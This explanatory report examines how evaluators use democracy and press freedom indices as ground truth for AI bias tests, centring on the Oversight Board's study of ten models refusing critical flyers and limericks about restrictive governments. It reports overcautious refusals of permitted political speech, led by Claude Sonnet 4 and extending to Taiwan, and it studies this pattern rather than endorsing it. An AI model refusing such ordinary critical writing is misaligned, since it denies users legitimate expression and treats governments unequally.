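# Using democracy and press freedom indices as ground truth in AI bias evaluations

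## What the indices are and how AI evaluations use them

Democracy and press freedom indices score countries on how democratic they are, how far their people enjoy political rights and civil liberties, or how freely their journalists can work. Political scientists, governments, investors and newspapers have relied on them for decades. In 2025 and 2026, researchers testing AI language models also used them as ground truth, meaning the reference answers or labels that an evaluator treats as correct when judging a model. An evaluator testing whether a chatbot treats repressive governments more gently than democratic ones has to decide which governments are repressive, and the quickest way to do that is to use an existing index.

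A bias evaluation of a language model tests whether the model's answers change with a detail that should not matter. The evaluator writes versions of a request that differ only in that detail, runs each version many times and compares the results. To compare countries, the evaluator changes the name of the country or of its leader. For example, the evaluator might request a poem that mocks each country's head of government and measure the refusal rate, which is the share of requests that the model declines.

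If the evaluator does this for 180 countries, the refusal rates will differ, but the rates alone don't show what the countries with high rates have in common. The model might refuse more often for small countries that rarely appear in its training text, for monarchies, or for countries at war. To show that it refuses more often for repressive governments, the evaluator also needs a rating of how repressive each government is.

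Some columns of that sort are easy to fill because the answer is a matter of record, as with a country's capital or, more or less, its population. Rating a country's freedom takes judgement. Evaluators could rate the countries themselves, but few people know 180 countries well, and a sceptical reader would suspect them of picking the ratings that produce a finding. Asking a language model for the ratings would be circular. A published index avoids these problems because its makers rated nearly every country on the same questions, for their own purposes, before anyone ran the test. But an evaluator who uses the index adopts all of its makers' judgements, including those the evaluator has never looked at.

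### The five indices

An index combines many indicators into a published score for each country. An indicator is one question or measure, such as how far the government censors the media.

*Freedom in the World* comes from Freedom House, a non-governmental organisation (NGO) in Washington. Freedom House (2026) dates the series to 1972, when Raymond Gastil, a specialist in regional studies, sorted 151 countries and 45 territories into Free, Partly Free and Not Free. The organisation still uses these classes, but now bases them on a score from 0 to 100. Analysts give each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions, ten about political rights and fifteen about civil liberties. The 2026 edition, published in March 2026, covers 195 countries and 13 territories in 2025, with scores ranging from 0 for South Sudan to 100 for Finland. Democracy Without Borders (2026), another NGO, counts 89 countries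 and territories as Free in that edition, 52 as Partly Free and 67 as Not Free.

Foundations, companies and individuals fund the *Freedom in the World* report, which takes no government money, according to the press release *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). The US government has long funded other Freedom House programmes, however. The web page *Freedom in the World 2026 Acknowledgements* (2026) lists Google and Meta as donors, but the summary booklet, Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), lists neither. Both companies develop language models, so an evaluator who tests their models against this index would be wise to mention the connection.

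V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is an academic project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Government organisations, the World Bank and research institutions fund it, according to a summary by the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais. Over 4,200 scholars and other country experts are involved, according to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026*. The data go back to 1789, and the 2026 release (version 16) includes 2025 scores for 179 countries.

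V-Dem publishes five democracy indices, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and they can differ considerably for the same country. V-Dem's release statement for version 16 gives the United States 0.74 on the Electoral Democracy Index for 2025 and 0.57 on the Liberal Democracy Index. The liberal index includes the electoral index and adds 20 indicators on matters such as equality before the law and judicial checks on the executive, according to *Democracy in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Davis-Castro, 2026), a guide to the indices for the US Congress. The phrase "the V-Dem score" therefore doesn't identify which index an evaluator used. The version matters too, because experts may revise their past ratings and the pool of experts changes with every release. V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) warns against comparing values between versions for these reasons.

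V-Dem's researchers also sort the countries into four regime categories. Democracy Without Borders gives the counts for 2025 as 31 liberal democracies, 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies.

The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a forecasting business within The Economist Group, has published its Democracy Index since 2006. Each country receives a score from 0 to 10 based on 60 indicators in five categories: electoral process and pluralism, civil liberties, the functioning of government, political participation and political culture. EIU classes each country as a full democracy, a flawed democracy, a hybrid regime or an authoritarian regime. EIU (2026) released the latest edition on 7 April 2026, with scores for 165 states and two territories. EIU names each edition after the year it covers, while Freedom House uses the year of publication, so the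 *Democracy Index 2025* and *Freedom in the World 2026* both cover 2025.

The EIU index draws on the country analysis that the company sells to banks, multinational firms and governments. The free summary, EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), opens with two pages of advertising for the company's services. The full report may require a subscription, as Davis-Castro points out, and this can make it harder for readers of an evaluation to check the labels.

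The American political scientist Ted Robert Gurr began the Polity dataset in the 1970s, and the Center for Systemic Peace, a small US research organisation, now publishes it. Much of the funding came from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research programme. Polity's coders rate how a country chooses its chief executive, what limits bind that executive and how openly political groups compete, but they mostly leave out civil liberties. Scores run from −10, for a hereditary monarch with absolute power, to +10, for a consolidated democracy. The Polity5 release scores independent states with more than half a million people annually from 1800 to 2018. This long series is useful to historians, but it is less suitable for testing a 2026 model because it lacks the coups, elections and crackdowns after 2018.

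The World Press Freedom Index, published by the Paris-based NGO Reporters Without Borders (known by its French initials, RSF), has a narrower subject than the other four. According to DW, the German international broadcaster, RSF defines press freedom as journalists' ability to choose, produce and spread news in the public interest without political, economic, legal or social interference and without threats to their safety. RSF has published the index since 2002. It scores 180 countries and territories from 0 to 100, with higher scores for freer media. The scores combine a tally of abuses against journalists and media outlets with press freedom specialists' answers to a questionnaire (RSF, 2022). RSF reports the results under five indicators, which cover the political, economic, legal, social and security conditions of journalism. The 2026 edition ranks Norway first for the tenth year in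 a row and Eritrea last (RSF, 2026).

RSF campaigns for press freedom as well as scoring countries on it. Its *2024 Activity Report* (2025) uses the words "activist NGO" and describes lawsuits, lobbying and drives to free jailed journalists. RSF's accounts for 2023 show income of about €12.5 million (RSF, 2024). About 54 percent came from institutional grants, which include money from the European Union and government ministries, and 22 percent came from private foundations. Most of the rest came from donations and sales of photo books and other products.

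For 2025, Freedom House announced a twentieth consecutive year of decline, while EIU announced that eight years of decline had given way to stability. Their country counts are much closer than these headlines. Freedom House recorded losses in 54 of 195 countries, so over 70 percent held steady or improved; EIU's figure is almost 75 percent. The publishers can differ more on single countries. Freedom House still rates the United States Free, with 81 points. EIU ranks it 34th in the world and V-Dem ranks it 51st, in a year when V-Dem's researchers stopped classing it as a liberal democracy. RSF, which looks only at the press, ranks it 64th.

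### Three jobs for an index

An evaluator can use an index as a sorting label, to group countries and compare a model's behaviour between the groups. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, divided countries with the help of Freedom House's ratings. It found that ten models refused, on average, 14 percent of requests for critical flyers and poems about permissive jurisdictions and 34 percent of those about restrictive ones.

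An evaluator can use an index as an answer key and grade the model's answers against it. In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) had six models rate press freedom in 180 countries and counted every departure from RSF's score as misalignment.

An index is an explanatory variable when the evaluator uses it to predict a model's behaviour. For instance, research on state media control has used press freedom scores to predict how favourably models write about a government in its country's language.

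A study can use the same index as both an answer key and a sorting label. Loaiza and colleagues measured how far the models departed from the RSF score and also used that score to explain where the departures were largest. The two uses are still worth distinguishing because they require different levels of accuracy. A sorting label only has to put each country on the right side of a cutoff. A five-point error in Norway's score wouldn't change its group, but the same error can put a country near the cutoff in the wrong one. An answer key has to be accurate to the point, because the evaluator counts any difference between the model's answer and the index as the model's error.

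When an index is used as an explanatory variable, its overall level hardly matters. If a publisher scored every country ten points too low, the estimated slope would not change. But an error shared by the index and the model can distort the result. For example, if the experts and the model's training text both drew on the same foreign news reports, scores and answers could move together for reasons unrelated to conditions in the country.

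### What a score measures, and how well

A fitness test illustrates the other terms. Suppose a coach wants to know how fit the members of a running club are. Fitness is the construct, the abstract quality that a measure is meant to capture. Nobody can observe it directly, so the coach takes each member's resting pulse, times a two-kilometre run and counts push-ups. These are the indicators, and a formula combines them into one number out of 100, which is the index. If a member has slept badly and scores 62 when her true fitness is 66, the four-point gap is measurement error. For a country, measurement error is the gap between its published score and its true level on the construct.

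Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences and not error. If the errors have nothing to do with how fit people really are, then

reliability = variance of true fitness ÷ (variance of true fitness + variance of error),

where variance is the usual statistical measure of spread. Say that true fitness in the club has a variance of 100 and the errors have a variance of 25. The reliability is 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8. Now the coach gives the same test to the ten best runners only. They resemble one another more, so the variance of their true fitness might be just 25, while the errors are as large as before. Reliability falls to 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5, and half of the variation among the ten is noise.

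An index's reliability depends on which countries are being compared. An index that easily separates Norway from Eritrea may still be little help in distinguishing two countries in the middle of the table. High reliability across the whole world therefore does not guarantee high reliability in an evaluation that compares, say, only members of the European Union.

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. A coach who gives push-ups too much weight will get stable numbers that mostly measure strength. A coach who is fond of certain members may mark them up every time, and repeating the test won't correct that. Averaging reduces random error, but it doesn't remove favouritism or a taste that all the coaches share.

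V-Dem publishes uncertainty ranges with its scores. The United States scores 0.57 on the Liberal Democracy Index, with a range of 0.51 to 0.62. V-Dem calls this range a 68 percent credibility interval, meaning that, given its statistical model, the true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying inside it. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, a 95 percent interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.68. Freedom House, EIU and RSF publish single numbers without ranges. Their scores also contain error, but evaluators have no published estimate of how much.

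### Why the indices are contested

Part of the dispute is about the expert coders, the country specialists who supply most of the raw data. Freedom House concedes that some subjectivity is unavoidable, and Davis-Castro lists subjective expert assessments among the reasons a country can fare differently across indices. Critics also object to the aggregation rule, the formula that turns many indicators into one score, because someone has to decide how much a censored newspaper should weigh against a fair election, and no fact settles that. The angriest objections concern political slant. Freedom House's stated assumption is that people best achieve freedom in liberal democratic societies, and not every government accepts this. The Al Jazeera Media Institute's *RSF's World Press Freedom Index* (2026) cites critics who say RSF's methods are Western-centric and undercount Palestinian casualties.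 When India fell 11 places in 2023, to 161st of 180, its government rejected the findings of an index it considered "non-transparent", as Rajpurohit reported in *Press freedom index* (2023). RSF replied that this was an attempt to destabilise the index.

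## Deciding what the country label has to measure

Before choosing an index, an evaluator should write down the claim that the evaluation will test, because similar claims can need different country labels. The claim might be that a chatbot refuses more often to criticise governments that nobody elected, governments that censor the press, governments that prosecute their critics, or governments that are repressive in some general sense. Norway and Eritrea would get opposite labels under all four versions, so the wording hardly matters for them. It matters for Turkey, which holds contested elections and also prosecutes people for insulting the president. It also matters for Germany, which Freedom House rates Free even though its criminal code has a special offence of insulting politicians and prosecutors use it. A label for "prosecutes critics" could put Germany and Turkey in the same group,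 while a label for "free" separates them.

### From a concept to a score

In their 2001 article *Measurement Validity*, the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier describe four levels, from an idea to a number. The background concept is everything people mean by a word such as "democracy", including meanings that conflict. The systematized concept is the one definition a researcher picks and spells out. Indicators are the things a coder can check to apply that definition, and scores are what the coder records for each country.

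The levels help identify what people disagree about. Someone who thinks democracy should include economic equality disagrees with the definition, while someone who accepts the definition but thinks the coders overlooked a rigged election disagrees with the score. For Adcock and Collier, measurement validity concerns only whether the scores capture the concept as the researcher defined it, so it doesn't cover the argument about equality.

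Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this thinking to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness*, published in 2021. They argue that many harms blamed on algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the measure used in its place. A standard example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developers usually have data on arrests, not crimes, and the police don't catch every group of offenders at the same rate. The software can therefore predict arrests well and still be wrong about reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach also treat fairness itself as a contested construct, so two people can disagree about whether a system is fair even if both read the data correctly.

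In 2025, Wallach and a larger group applied the four levels to testing generative AI in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They argue that evaluators tend to go straight from the background concept to a test without writing down a definition. This gap is easy to overlook when evaluators borrow an index, because the index comes with a written definition, but one its publisher wrote for a different purpose.

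### Narrow and broad democracy

In 1942, the economist Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy narrowly, as a system in which politicians compete for people's votes and the winners get the power to decide. Later scholars in this tradition, such as Adam Przeworski, count a country as a democracy if it fills its highest offices through elections that the government can lose. Robert Dahl's broader definition also requires that nearly all adults can vote and that people are free to speak, organise and get information from independent sources. V-Dem based its Electoral Democracy Index on Dahl's definition, so the index includes freedom of expression, despite its name. Still broader definitions add courts that can restrain the government, or equality between social groups in rights and resources. V-Dem has separate indices for these.

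Switzerland before 1971 can be labeled a full or a partial democracy without any coding error, depending on the definition used. Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until that year. Polity, which looks at competition for power and limits on the executive, still gives Switzerland its top score of +10 for the decades before. On Dahl's definition, a country that shut half its adults out of elections was a partial democracy at best.

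A narrow definition of democracy requires fewer judgements, since coders can mostly check who stood, who won and whether the loser left office. It also lets researchers test whether democracies respect rights, because respect for rights isn't part of the definition. But it still counts a government as democratic if it wins a real election and then jails journalists, which would surprise most readers of an AI evaluation. A broad definition is closer to ordinary usage, but it combines elections, courts and press freedom. If a model treats countries with high scores more generously, an evaluator can't tell which of these explains the difference.

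Some countries get the same classification under every standard definition of democracy. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English, ChatGPT answered that people don't generally consider it one. In Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition. That is fair as a general point about the word, but China has no contested national elections, so it fails even Schumpeter's test. The choice of definition matters for countries in the middle, so an evaluator who includes them has to pick one.

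### Two meanings of "unbiased"

The evaluator also has to decide what an unbiased model would do. Under a standard of equal treatment, the model responds to a request in the same way whichever country the request names. A standard of accuracy instead requires the model's answers to follow the facts, so they differ between countries when the facts do.

The same result can pass one standard and fail the other. Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether each of 100 governments, 50 democracies and 50 autocracies, jailed any journalists last year, and the model answers yes for 5 of the democracies and 40 of the autocracies. Under the equal treatment standard, this gap of 70 percentage points is a large bias against autocracies. But if those 45 governments did jail journalists and the other 55 did not, the model made no mistakes and passes the accuracy standard. A model that answered yes for 22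 countries in each group would treat the groups equally, but at least 35 of its 100 answers would be wrong.

An evaluation that tests for equal treatment uses an index only to sort countries into groups. The index has to be much more exact when it serves as the answer key, as it often does in evaluations that test for accuracy.

Whether to judge a response by equal treatment or by accuracy depends mostly on the request. Equal treatment is the natural standard for a protest flyer because there is no correct flyer, while a question about jailed journalists has a correct answer. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts the Oversight Board's study of political refusals with a proposed US Federal Trade Commission policy statement on AI companies that secretly distort answers to factual questions. The Board's main finding is about unequal treatment, whereas the Commission is concerned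 with accuracy, and a company could fix either problem without fixing the other.

An evaluation of equal treatment also has to state who should be treated equally. Anthropic's evaluation of political even-handedness pairs requests from opposing sides, mostly in US politics. Claude scored 94 percent on it, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A model could do very well on this evaluation and still treat the kings of Thailand and Britain differently.

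### What the Oversight Board tested

In March 2026, the Oversight Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It chose five restrictive jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five permissive ones (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each jurisdiction, it used four targets: a high office, the person holding it, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. Two of the seven prompts were requests for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were yes-or-no questions about whether the target had done a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest. The last two were requests for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

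Repeating everything five times brings the total to 14,000 requests. Technical failures removed 476, leaving 13,524 responses. All the prompts were in English. The Board's short model names can mislead, because the version it calls Claude Sonnet 4 is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

The Board counted outright refusals together with flyers that praised their target or stayed neutral, limericks with no negative references, and opinions that weighed both sides without reaching yes or no. Automatic classifiers decided which responses counted as refusals. Pairs of human reviewers then checked a fresh sample of 390 responses without seeing the classifiers' decisions, and the classifiers matched the reviewers' agreed verdict 97 percent of the time. The Board describes no comparable check on the country labels, although mislabeling one country would put about 400 responses on critical material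 in the wrong group.

The gap in refusals, 34 percent against 14, appeared only for critical material. Calvert puts the refusal rate for such material about China at 45 percent. The models refused 41 percent of opinion requests in both groups. The Oversight Board reports that they refused 94 percent of violent requests about permissive jurisdictions and 92 percent about restrictive ones, a difference that was not significant. Those two figures may be swapped, because the Board's regression points to slightly more refusals for restrictive jurisdictions. Grok 4 Fast, the only model with a sizeable difference, also refused more violent requests about restrictive jurisdictions (89 percent) than about permissive ones (61 percent).

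If models simply avoided restrictive countries as a subject, they should have dodged opinion questions about those countries more often too, but the rates were equal.

The average for critical material also combines models that behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59 percent of requests about restrictive jurisdictions and 16 percent about permissive ones. Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models had gaps of 26 to 30 percentage points. GPT-5.2 refused at almost the same rate for both groups (24 and 23 percent), and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests about either. A claim about "AI models" in general is too broad, because at least three of the ten didn't show the pattern.

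No company has publicly disputed the method in the main press coverage. Tang, reporting for the Associated Press, received no immediate replies. A month later, Meta declined to comment to Osmonbekov at Fortune, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* points out that the Board has no formal power over most of these firms. The Board would like to extend its work to AI companies. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, and one of Meta's models was in the test, though the Board says Meta had no role in the research.

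### A legal label and a "repressive" one

The Oversight Board started from a broad concern about governments that stifle political speech, but it defines a restrictive jurisdiction narrowly, as one that has explicit laws against criticizing authority, such as lèse-majesté laws against insulting a monarch, and actively enforces them. A permissive jurisdiction has no such laws or hardly ever enforces them, so a monarchy with a dormant insult law can count as permissive.

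Whether a law exists does little to distinguish countries, since defamation is a crime in 160 of them, according to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, which the Board cites. The classification therefore depends mostly on enforcement, for which the Board used Freedom House scores as a proxy. It took items D1 to D4 from *Freedom in the World* and items C1 to C3 from *Freedom on the Net*, the organisation's separate report on internet freedom. It also checked that both reports rated all five restrictive jurisdictions Not Free.

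These items cover much more than laws against criticism. D1 is about independent media, D2 about religious expression, D3 about academic freedom, and D4 about whether people can give their views on sensitive topics without fear of surveillance or retribution. C1 covers legal protection for free expression and the independence of the courts, C2 covers laws that punish online activity, and C3 covers whether the authorities actually penalise people for it. C3 comes closest to what the Board wanted. D2 matches it poorly, since a government can persecute a religious minority without prosecuting anyone for mocking the president. The Board gives no cut-off for any of the items, so another researcher could not use them to classify an eleventh country.

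The study's summary describes the result more broadly, saying that the models are more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise "repressive regimes, as measured by" Freedom House. But the methods section warns that the classification is "not a holistic qualitative assessment of respect for freedom of expression". Suzor, one of the Board members who led the research, stays closer to the methods in the commentary *An Export We Don’t Want*, writing that the Board chose countries by their laws and enforcement, "as confirmed by" Freedom House's ratings. In the Reuters article *Meta Oversight Board finds top AI models less likely to criticize repressive*, Singh (2026) left the legal test out of the account of the sorting and wrote that Freedom House rankings split the jurisdictions into the two groups, although he mentioned the laws further down. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says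 top AI models are stifling political speech* also says the Board sorted countries by those rankings.

Anyone who objects to Freedom House's politics would then think the whole study depends on the organization's ratings, even though the Board could defend most of its labels by pointing to statutes and court cases. Few people would need an index to agree, for example, that Thailand enforces its lèse-majesté law.

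But the study can't show which of the two descriptions fits the models' behaviour, because they coincide in this sample. Freedom House rates all five restrictive jurisdictions Not Free and all five permissive ones Free. An evaluator could separate the two by adding Free countries that enforce insult laws, such as Germany, and Not Free countries that silence critics mainly by other means. If refusals follow the law, models should also tend to refuse requests to criticise the German chancellor.

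The legal explanation already fits Turkey poorly. Turkish prosecutors open thousands of cases a year for insulting the president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer that the Oversight Board requested about President Erdoğan. Both models refused all five flyers about the King of Cambodia. Gemini's reasoning for the Thai and Cambodian kings nearly always mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté. This suggests that the refusals are linked to well-known laws protecting monarchs, although, as the Board warns, a model's stated reasons are unreliable evidence of what caused its behaviour.

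### When unequal treatment might be reasonable

A defender of the models could argue that only like cases require equal treatment, and that these cases differ. Thai law allows three to fifteen years in prison for each insult to the king. Someone who hands out a flyer in Bangkok runs a risk that someone in London does not, and a cautious model might take this into account. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) distinguish between refusals that protect people from harm and refusals that suppress politically sensitive content. They reduce a request to its topic and ask the model whether it can answer questions about that topic. They count a refusal at this point as censorship, since the topic alone contains no harmful request.

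The Oversight Board replies, in effect, that the user was in Australia, where such criticism is legal. The wording of the flyer request weakens this reply, because it said there was a protest in the jurisdiction itself, for example in Thailand, and never mentioned Australia. A model reached through an API normally receives only the text of the request and the system prompt, not the user's IP address. The Board's own example is a group of demonstrators in Brisbane who want a flyer about events in China or Saudi Arabia, and none of the seven prompts tests that case.

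The limericks are better evidence for the Board's concern, because that prompt doesn't mention a protest or put anyone in danger on a street. Most models refused limericks less often than flyers, which fits the idea that some of the refusals respond to perceived danger. Even for flyers, though, a model could write the text and warn the user about the legal risk.

The opinion answers are harder to judge by either standard. When the models did answer, they were less likely to recommend supporting restrictive governments, but more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against them. By the standard of equal treatment, both are bias, in opposite directions. Someone who cares about accuracy might accept the lower support as a response to real abuses, but the advice on protest is harder to accept. Of the 232 answers that found no good reason to protest against a restrictive government,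 133 mentioned "risk" in their reasoning, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive ones. Protesting in those countries is risky, but the models were asked whether there were good reasons to join.

Democracy indices don't contain the right answers to such questions. Grok 4 Fast answered favourably about Chile, a free country, only 2 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 answered favourably about China every time. Nobody can tell from Freedom House's scores how often a fair judge would approve of the Chilean president.

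### Taiwan

Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, and the Oversight Board labelled it permissive. Taiwan still had the fifth-highest refusal rate for critical material, above Turkey. In the Board's figures, the average refusal rate across the ten models was 23.5 percent for Taiwan and about 11 percent for the other four permissive jurisdictions. The two Claude models account for roughly three-fifths of the difference. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5 percent of those about the other four.

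Taiwan's own laws can't explain this. A likelier reason is that Beijing claims the island, so text about its government is full of dispute. In January 2025, Wired found that DeepSeek's chatbot would not answer questions about Taiwan's political status or who its president, William Lai, is (Taipei Times, 2025). In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty to 17 models in Chinese and in English, and 15 gave inconsistent results across the two languages. The evidence is thin, because there were only ten questions and Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, did most of the scoring himself. Answers had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty to pass, so a reader who considers that status unsettled would score them differently. Even so, the results support the view that models treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject for reasons unrelated to its speech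 laws.

"Permissive" remains the right label for Taiwan if the claim is about laws against criticism, and the refusal rate for Taiwan then counts as evidence against a purely legal explanation. Taiwan might instead need to be grouped with China if the claim is about subjects that an authoritarian government treats as sensitive.

The Board's breakdown of the Taiwan figures by model appears to contain a labelling error, which affects how much the result says about Chinese models. The table gives each model's refusal rate for Taiwan and its average for the other four permissive jurisdictions. Since each jurisdiction received the same number of requests, the overall permissive rate should be close to

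(4 × average of the other four + Taiwan) ÷ 5.

For Claude Sonnet 4 this is (4 × 7.5 + 47.5) ÷ 5 = 15.5 percent, which rounds to the 16 percent in the Board's text. For five other models, the numbers match only if the rows are swapped.

| Model | Permissive refusal rate in the text | Rate implied by the row under its name | Row that fits, and the rate it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 4.1% | DeepSeek-V3, 1.0% |
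| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 7.1% | DeepSeek-R1, 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 0% | Gemini 3 Pro, 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 1.0% | Gemini 3 Flash, 7.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 31.1% | GPT-5 mini, 22.9% |

The numbers seem to be listed in alphabetical order of the models' names, but the names beside them are in a different order. As printed, Gemini 3 Flash refused 25 percent of the requests about Taiwan, although the text says it refused no critical material. If the rows are exchanged, the 25 percent belongs to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that refused under 3 percent for the other four, and Google's two models refused few or none of the requests about Taiwan. The averages across all ten models stay the same.

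### Ten countries, whatever the number of answers

The study has 13,524 responses, but its sample size for comparing kinds of government is ten, the number of countries. Another thousand requests about Thailand would give a more precise refusal rate for Thailand. They would add no evidence about whether restrictive countries in general have high rates, because Thailand would still be one country.

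A simple test with ten countries uses only their ranks by refusal rate. According to The New Humanitarian, China, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia had the highest rates. Taiwan was fifth. The Oversight Board reports that every restrictive jurisdiction had a higher rate than every permissive one except Taiwan, so Turkey, the remaining restrictive jurisdiction, must be sixth. The restrictive group therefore holds ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

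If the label had nothing to do with refusals, any five of the ten ranks would be equally likely to fall to the restrictive group. The number of ways to choose five from ten is

10! ÷ (5! × 5!) = 252.

Only two of these splits are at least as lopsided in the same direction: the observed one and the perfect split with ranks 1 to 5. The chance of such a result is therefore 2 ÷ 252, or about 0.008. Two more splits are equally lopsided the other way, with the permissive group on top, so the two-sided p-value is 4 ÷ 252, or about 0.016. A perfect split would have given a two-sided p-value of about 0.008, which is the lowest this test can produce without more countries, however many prompts are added.

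The Board used a more elaborate regression, which allows for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, and estimated that the odds of refusing critical material were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, with a 95 percent interval from 2.75 to 27. The interval is wide because the number of countries is small. The regression assumes that the label has the same effect on every model's odds of refusing, which fits poorly with the results for GPT-5.2, whose refusal rates barely differed by label.

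Both calculations are easiest to interpret when countries are sampled at random, but the Board chose these ten deliberately. It wanted restrictive jurisdictions that are well represented in debates about content moderation, and permissive ones that would add geographic variety and allow a comparison between monarchies. The figure of 0.016 therefore describes how unusual the ordering of these ten would be if the labels were shuffled among them. It does not measure the strength of evidence about the other 57 or so places that Freedom House rates Not Free, and it does not cover Partly Free countries.

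Choosing prominent cases probably also widens the gap. China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand are famous for punishing critics, so a model's training text is likely to contain many warnings about it. The same text may contain very little about insulting the president of Equatorial Guinea. Drawing countries at random from each group, with the labels fixed in advance, would test this with little extra work. If the refusals depend on how well known the punishment is, a random draw of Not Free countries would show a smaller gap, and the proper label would be something like "widely known to punish criticism".

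Evaluators need to set the labels before they see the results, because changing labels afterwards can make a result look stronger than it is. Suppose an evaluator sees Taiwan in fifth place, decides that the label should mean "politically sensitive to an authoritarian government", and moves Taiwan to the other group. The six sensitive places now hold ranks 1 to 6. There are 210 ways to choose six from ten, so the two-sided p-value falls to 2 ÷ 210, or just under 0.01. The new definition may well be better, but the evaluator can't test it on these ten countries after using their results to choose it.

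## Reading how each index is built

Once an evaluator has defined what the country label has to measure, the next step is to check whether an index measures it. This takes more than reading the index's name and summary, because two publishers can score the same events differently. They may ask different people, handle disagreement among those people differently, or combine the answers with a different formula.

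### V-Dem's experts

V-Dem's staff fill in the factual indicators from existing sources, and outside experts answer the questions that require judgement about how things work in practice. V-Dem aims for at least five experts on each of these judgement questions for every country and year (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *V-Dem Methodology v16*). The average for version 16 was 5.1, but V-Dem says it can't always find five for small, little-studied countries.

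About 85 percent of V-Dem's experts are academics. V-Dem wants at least three of the five to be nationals or permanent residents of the country, partly to avoid a Western bias, but makes exceptions where independent experts are scarce or would be in danger. It turns away people with close ties to a political party or to senior officials. Freedom House publishes its analysts' names, but V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret for their safety and because governments have a motive to influence them.

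Seraphine Maerz, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, points out that V-Dem's experts don't record the facts behind their scores. She proposes a pilot in which a language model would draft background notes with references for the experts to verify. If V-Dem adopted this, a model's mistakes could get into the scores that evaluators use to grade models.

The experts work separately and mostly choose from ordered levels. For example, a question about election violence by people outside the government has five levels, from 0 (widespread violence throughout the election period) to 4 (none). Level 2, "somewhat", means limited outbursts for a day or two in a small part of the country, and level 3, "almost", means a few isolated acts in which nobody died. The experts also state how confident they are in each rating.

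Such answers have an order but no fixed distances between them. The step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4, so averaging the ratings means guessing that the steps are equal. The experts may also read the levels differently, despite the descriptions. Marquardt and Pemstein (2018), in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, warn that the plain average of expert ratings can be inaccurate for these reasons.

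### The measurement model

V-Dem uses an item response model, a technique from educational testing, to combine its experts' ratings. In testing, the model estimates students' ability using only their right and wrong answers, while allowing for some questions being harder than others. V-Dem treats countries as the students and experts as the questions, and the model allows for some experts being harder to please or more erratic than others.

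The model assumes that a country has a true level on a continuous scale. Each expert perceives this level with some error, then picks an answer by comparing the perceived level with personal thresholds. Suppose the true level of electoral peace in a country is 0.5, and two experts both perceive it without error. Expert A answers "almost" for anything between 0.3 and 1.2, so she gives the country a 3. Expert B is stricter and answers "somewhat" for anything between 0 and 0.8, so he gives it a 2.

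An expert's reliability depends on the size of the errors. If B's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the chance that he answers 2 is

Φ((0.8 − 0.5) ÷ s) − Φ((0 − 0.5) ÷ s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With s = 0.25, the chance is 0.885 − 0.023, or about 0.86. With s = 1, it is 0.618 − 0.309, or about 0.31, so he would pick some other level more than two-thirds of the time.

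V-Dem's model estimates the countries' levels, the experts' thresholds and the size of the experts' errors together, because none of these is known in advance. It searches for combinations of values that would make the actual ratings likely. The model gives more weight to experts whose ratings rise and fall with those of their colleagues. This usually makes sense, but it also reduces the influence of an expert who is right when the others are wrong. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the full version, which has more parts than this sketch.

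The estimation needs some cases that more than one expert has rated. If A only rates Chile and B only rates Peru, a 3 for Chile and a 2 for Peru could reflect a difference between the countries or between the experts. V-Dem gets some of this overlap from anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases. Everyone who rates a vignette has the same facts, so if A gives it a 3 and B gives it a 2, the difference between the Chile and Peru scores may well come from the experts. V-Dem introduced vignettes in its 2015/2016 update and now has them for nearly every question that experts answer. They are optional, and an expert who agrees to do them usually sees them for only a fifth of the questions.

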